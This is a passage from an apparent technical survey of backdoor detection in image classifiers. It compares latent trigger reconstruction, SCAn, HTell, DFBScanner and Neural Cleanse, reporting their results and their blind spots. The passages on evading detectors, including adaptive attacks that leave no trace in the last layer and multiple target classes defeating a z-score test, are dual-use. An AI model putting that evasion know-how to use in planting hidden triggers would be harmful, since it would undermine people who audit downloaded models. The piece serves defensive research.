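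This search is much easier than the one over pixels because it involves only the last layer, which is linear. Using 5 percent of GTSRB as clean data gives about 1,960 pictures, which with 42 rival classes makes about 82,000 conditions. For each rival class, only the picture that needs the largest push matters, so 42 conditions remain. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it without getting stuck at a poor solution.

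If there were only two classes, the length of s would be the distance from the boundary to the furthest clean picture on the other side. A backdoor tends to pull the boundary of the target class towards the other classes, which shortens this distance. Iwahana and colleagues compute the length of s for every class, subtract the mean length and divide by the standard deviation. They flag a class as a backdoor target if the result falls below a threshold that depends on the dataset.

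On each of three datasets, the experiments covered six kinds of backdoor: two small image triggers, a blended picture, a warp, a learned faint pattern and an input-specific trigger. Triggered pictures made up 10 percent of the training data.

| Dataset | Threshold | Target class, six backdoored networks | Lowest clean class, same networks | Lowest class, one clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 | −1.48 |
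| GTSRB | −2.0 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −3.5 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 | −2.45 |

The method found the target class in all 18 networks. The input-specific trigger, which SCAn handled poorly, gave the lowest score on every dataset. But three clean networks are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and an examiner with a new dataset would have to choose the threshold without knowing whether the network has a backdoor. Tiny ImageNet needs a lower threshold partly because, with 200 classes, a few scores are likely to fall below −2 by chance.

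Using the mean and standard deviation also has a drawback that SCAn avoids by using medians. With ten classes, no score can fall below −3, however short the shift. If two of the ten are target classes with equally short shifts, neither can score below −2.0, so a network with two backdoors could pass the test. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single target class.

This search should miss a source-specific backdoor for the same reason that Neural Cleanse does, because s has to move pictures from every class. Restricting the calculation to one source class at a time would take little compute, but the experiments covered only source-agnostic backdoors.

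Iwahana and colleagues remove a backdoor by training the network further to give the correct label even after s has been added to a clean picture's representation. Average attack success fell from over 98 percent to 2.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and to 0.4 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on GTSRB and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet. The repair worked almost as well when they used the shift of a random class at each training step, which left average attack success at 3.9 to 4.7 percent. An examiner could therefore repair a suspect network without knowing the target class, although accuracy fell further with this method on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

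### Stamping the reconstruction on clean inputs

An examiner could try to supply the triggered inputs SCAn lacks by stamping a reconstructed trigger on clean stop signs and adding them to the "speed limit" pool before running the test. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues tried this, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would help.

The main problem is that the search returns a pattern for every label, infected or not. Even in a clean network, the pattern for "yield" moves more than 99 percent of clean pictures into the yield class, where they could form a second group. If the examiner stamps pictures for all 43 labels, every class becomes a mixture. If they stamp pictures only for the label they suspect, SCAn may report that class because it is the only mixture. A high J would then result from the unusual pictures the examiner added. The evidence of a backdoor is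 the pattern's small size, which the examiner knows before running SCAn.

An imperfect reconstruction would also make J inaccurate. Wang and colleagues measured the neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the trigger. On GTSRB, their average activation was 42.9 for clean pictures, 304.1 with the original trigger and 270.1 with the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction reproduced 87 percent of the increase. In a face-recognition network with a different kind of backdoor, it reproduced only 40 percent. Because J grows with the square of the gap between triggered and native inputs, it would fall to 76 percent of its true value in the first network and 16 percent in the second if that gap shrank in the same proportion as the increase in activation.

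The effect of a reconstruction error on J also depends on the error's direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variance was 100 along the lighting axis and 1 along the other, and the triggered signs lay 6 units away along the second axis. With 900 native and 100 triggered inputs, the correct split gives a J of 90 × 6² = 3,240. An error of 3 units along the lighting axis changes J by only about 8. The same error along the second axis changes the gap to 3 or 9 units, and J to 810 or 7,290. Neither search takes these variances into account, so a pattern that looks nearly right may give a misleading J.

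SCAn has its greatest advantage over older detectors on source-specific backdoors, but ordinary searches don't reconstruct the triggers for these backdoors. Pictures stamped with a reconstructed trigger would therefore be available mainly in cases where the examiner needs SCAn least.

A better use for the reconstruction is to find real triggered inputs. Wang and colleagues built a filter that flags an incoming picture if it strongly activates the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the filter missed fewer than 2 percent of triggered pictures in four of the six networks, but 4.3 and 28.5 percent in the other two. Someone who runs the downloaded network could collect the flagged pictures and inspect them for a common mark.

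### Random vectors in the last layer

An examiner can also test the last layer without any pictures. HTell, the method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), feeds random vectors directly into that layer in place of representations. It relies on the observation that a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the region that the last layer assigns to the target class, so more random vectors should land in that region or produce a strong response for that class.

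A last layer with two inputs and two classes shows the effect. Suppose the inputs h₁ and h₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and class A's score is h₁ while class B's is h₂. Each class wins half the time. If training on triggered inputs changes A's score to h₁ + 0.5h₂, A wins whenever h₁ is greater than 0.5h₂, which happens 75 percent of the time. This imbalance is visible without showing the network a trigger.

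HTell first passes a small batch of noise images through the network to find the range of its representations. If they are never negative, HTell generates random vectors with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For most other networks, it draws the values from a normal distribution centred on zero. It then computes the probabilities that the last layer assigns to each class and usually averages them over the random vectors. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports the model as backdoored and names that class as the target.

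Clean networks don't divide random vectors evenly either, so the threshold has to be set using other models. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set it and to choose the other settings for each type of network. They call the method data-free because it needs no images, but an examiner still needs similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

HTell detected 99.03 percent of 4,850 other backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11 percent), taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The triggers included patches, blended images, warps and input-specific patterns. In a separate test, HTell also detected all 44 networks with a backdoor designed to bring triggered and benign representations close together. HTell does not compare those representations, so it does not depend on the gap between them that SCAn needs.

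Most of these networks were trained with the trigger in about 10 percent of their pictures, far more than in the SCAn experiments. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, HTell found all 48 backdoored networks at 10 percent and 43 of 48 at 1 percent. If an examiner screened a large collection in which one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the rates above would give about 21 false alarms for each correct detection.

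All-to-all backdoors have no single target class, so no one class stands out. To detect them, Yu and colleagues compare a model's averages for all the classes with the typical averages of clean models. This version found 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models, but it can't identify a target class.

HTell is weak against attackers who anticipate it. When the researchers trained networks to leave no trace in the last layer, HTell detected only 10.7 percent of them on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 percent on GTSRB. Probing one stage earlier in the network raised these figures to 92.1 and 89.3 percent, but the attacker in this test had not prepared for the change.

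### Reading the weights

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same layer without running it. Each class has a list of weights and a bias, a constant added to its score. Training on a triggered picture labelled "speed limit" moves that class's weights towards the picture's representation and raises its bias. Training on pictures of real speed-limit signs has the same kind of effect, so the examiner has to look for an unusual change.

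A backdoor affects the target class's weights differently from one network to another. In some of the networks the researchers plotted, the target class had clearly larger weights on average. In one with a blended trigger, its average weight looked ordinary but its bias was the highest of all. Their program, DFBScanner, therefore combines up to 62 measurements, such as the mean weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias and the angle between one class's weights and those of the others. It averages the selected measurements into a score for each class and compares these scores with the average scores from clean models. If the two sets differ too much, it reports the model as backdoored and names the class with the highest score as the target.

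On a test set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.17 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two clean ones (0.95 percent). An older method that uses only the average weight detected 64.1 percent and wrongly flagged 11.4 percent. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner's detection rate stayed the same, but its false positive rate rose to 4.19 percent. It was least accurate on CIFAR-10, where it detected 90.2 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7.1 percent of the clean ones. A scan took about one millisecond, but setting up the program required another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models.

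In the same tests, Neural Cleanse found 54.2 percent of the backdoors on GTSRB and wrongly flagged 12.8 percent of clean models. The low detection rate is consistent with its method, which searches for small patches, because most of the triggers were not patches. Some results for older detectors are identical in the HTell and DFBScanner papers even though the test sets differ in size, so comparisons with those detectors should be treated with some caution.

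The two papers share several authors and much of their experimental design, so they don't confirm each other independently. Their main test sets consist of source-agnostic backdoors, with separate tests for all-to-all ones but no category for triggers that work on only one source class. Such a backdoor might change the last layer less, because the representation of a triggered stop sign still depends partly on the sign. If HTell or DFBScanner still named a target class, the examiner could run pairwise Neural Cleanse for that class alone, which would take 42 searches on GTSRB instead of 1,806.

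### Choosing a method

The table lists the main methods by the evidence an examiner may have. "Reference models" are models of the same type that the examiner knows to be clean or backdoored.

| Evidence at hand | Method | What it reports | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set, the network and a clean set | SCAn, offline | Infected class, with a suspect group of inputs | Too few triggered inputs, many input-specific triggers, tasks with two or three classes |
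| Full training set with large classes, but no clean set | SPECTRE | Inputs to remove | Small classes, a poor estimate of the triggered share |
| Live inputs and a clean set | SCAn, online | Triggered inputs | Roughly the first 50 triggered inputs, triggers that appear rarely |
| Live inputs and about 30 clean pictures per class | Beatrix | Triggered inputs, or an infected class once enough have arrived | Networks trained to defeat it |
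| Input from a known incident and the full training set | Tracing method of Shan and colleagues | Training inputs behind the incident | Other backdoors, changes made directly to the weights |
| About ten captured triggered inputs and the model | BEAGLE | The trigger, and a scanner that reports other infected models | Types of attack unlike the captured one |
| Model and clean data | Neural Cleanse | Infected model and class, with an approximate trigger | Source-specific triggers, large triggers, many target classes |
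| Model and clean data | Latent reconstruction by Iwahana and colleagues | Infected class, with an approximate shift | Several target classes; untested on source-specific triggers |
| Model and reference models | HTell | Infected model, usually with its target class | Attackers who anticipate it; no separate test on single-source triggers |
| Weights of the last layer and reference models | DFBScanner | Infected model and class | Backdoors that barely change the last layer; no separate test on single-source triggers |
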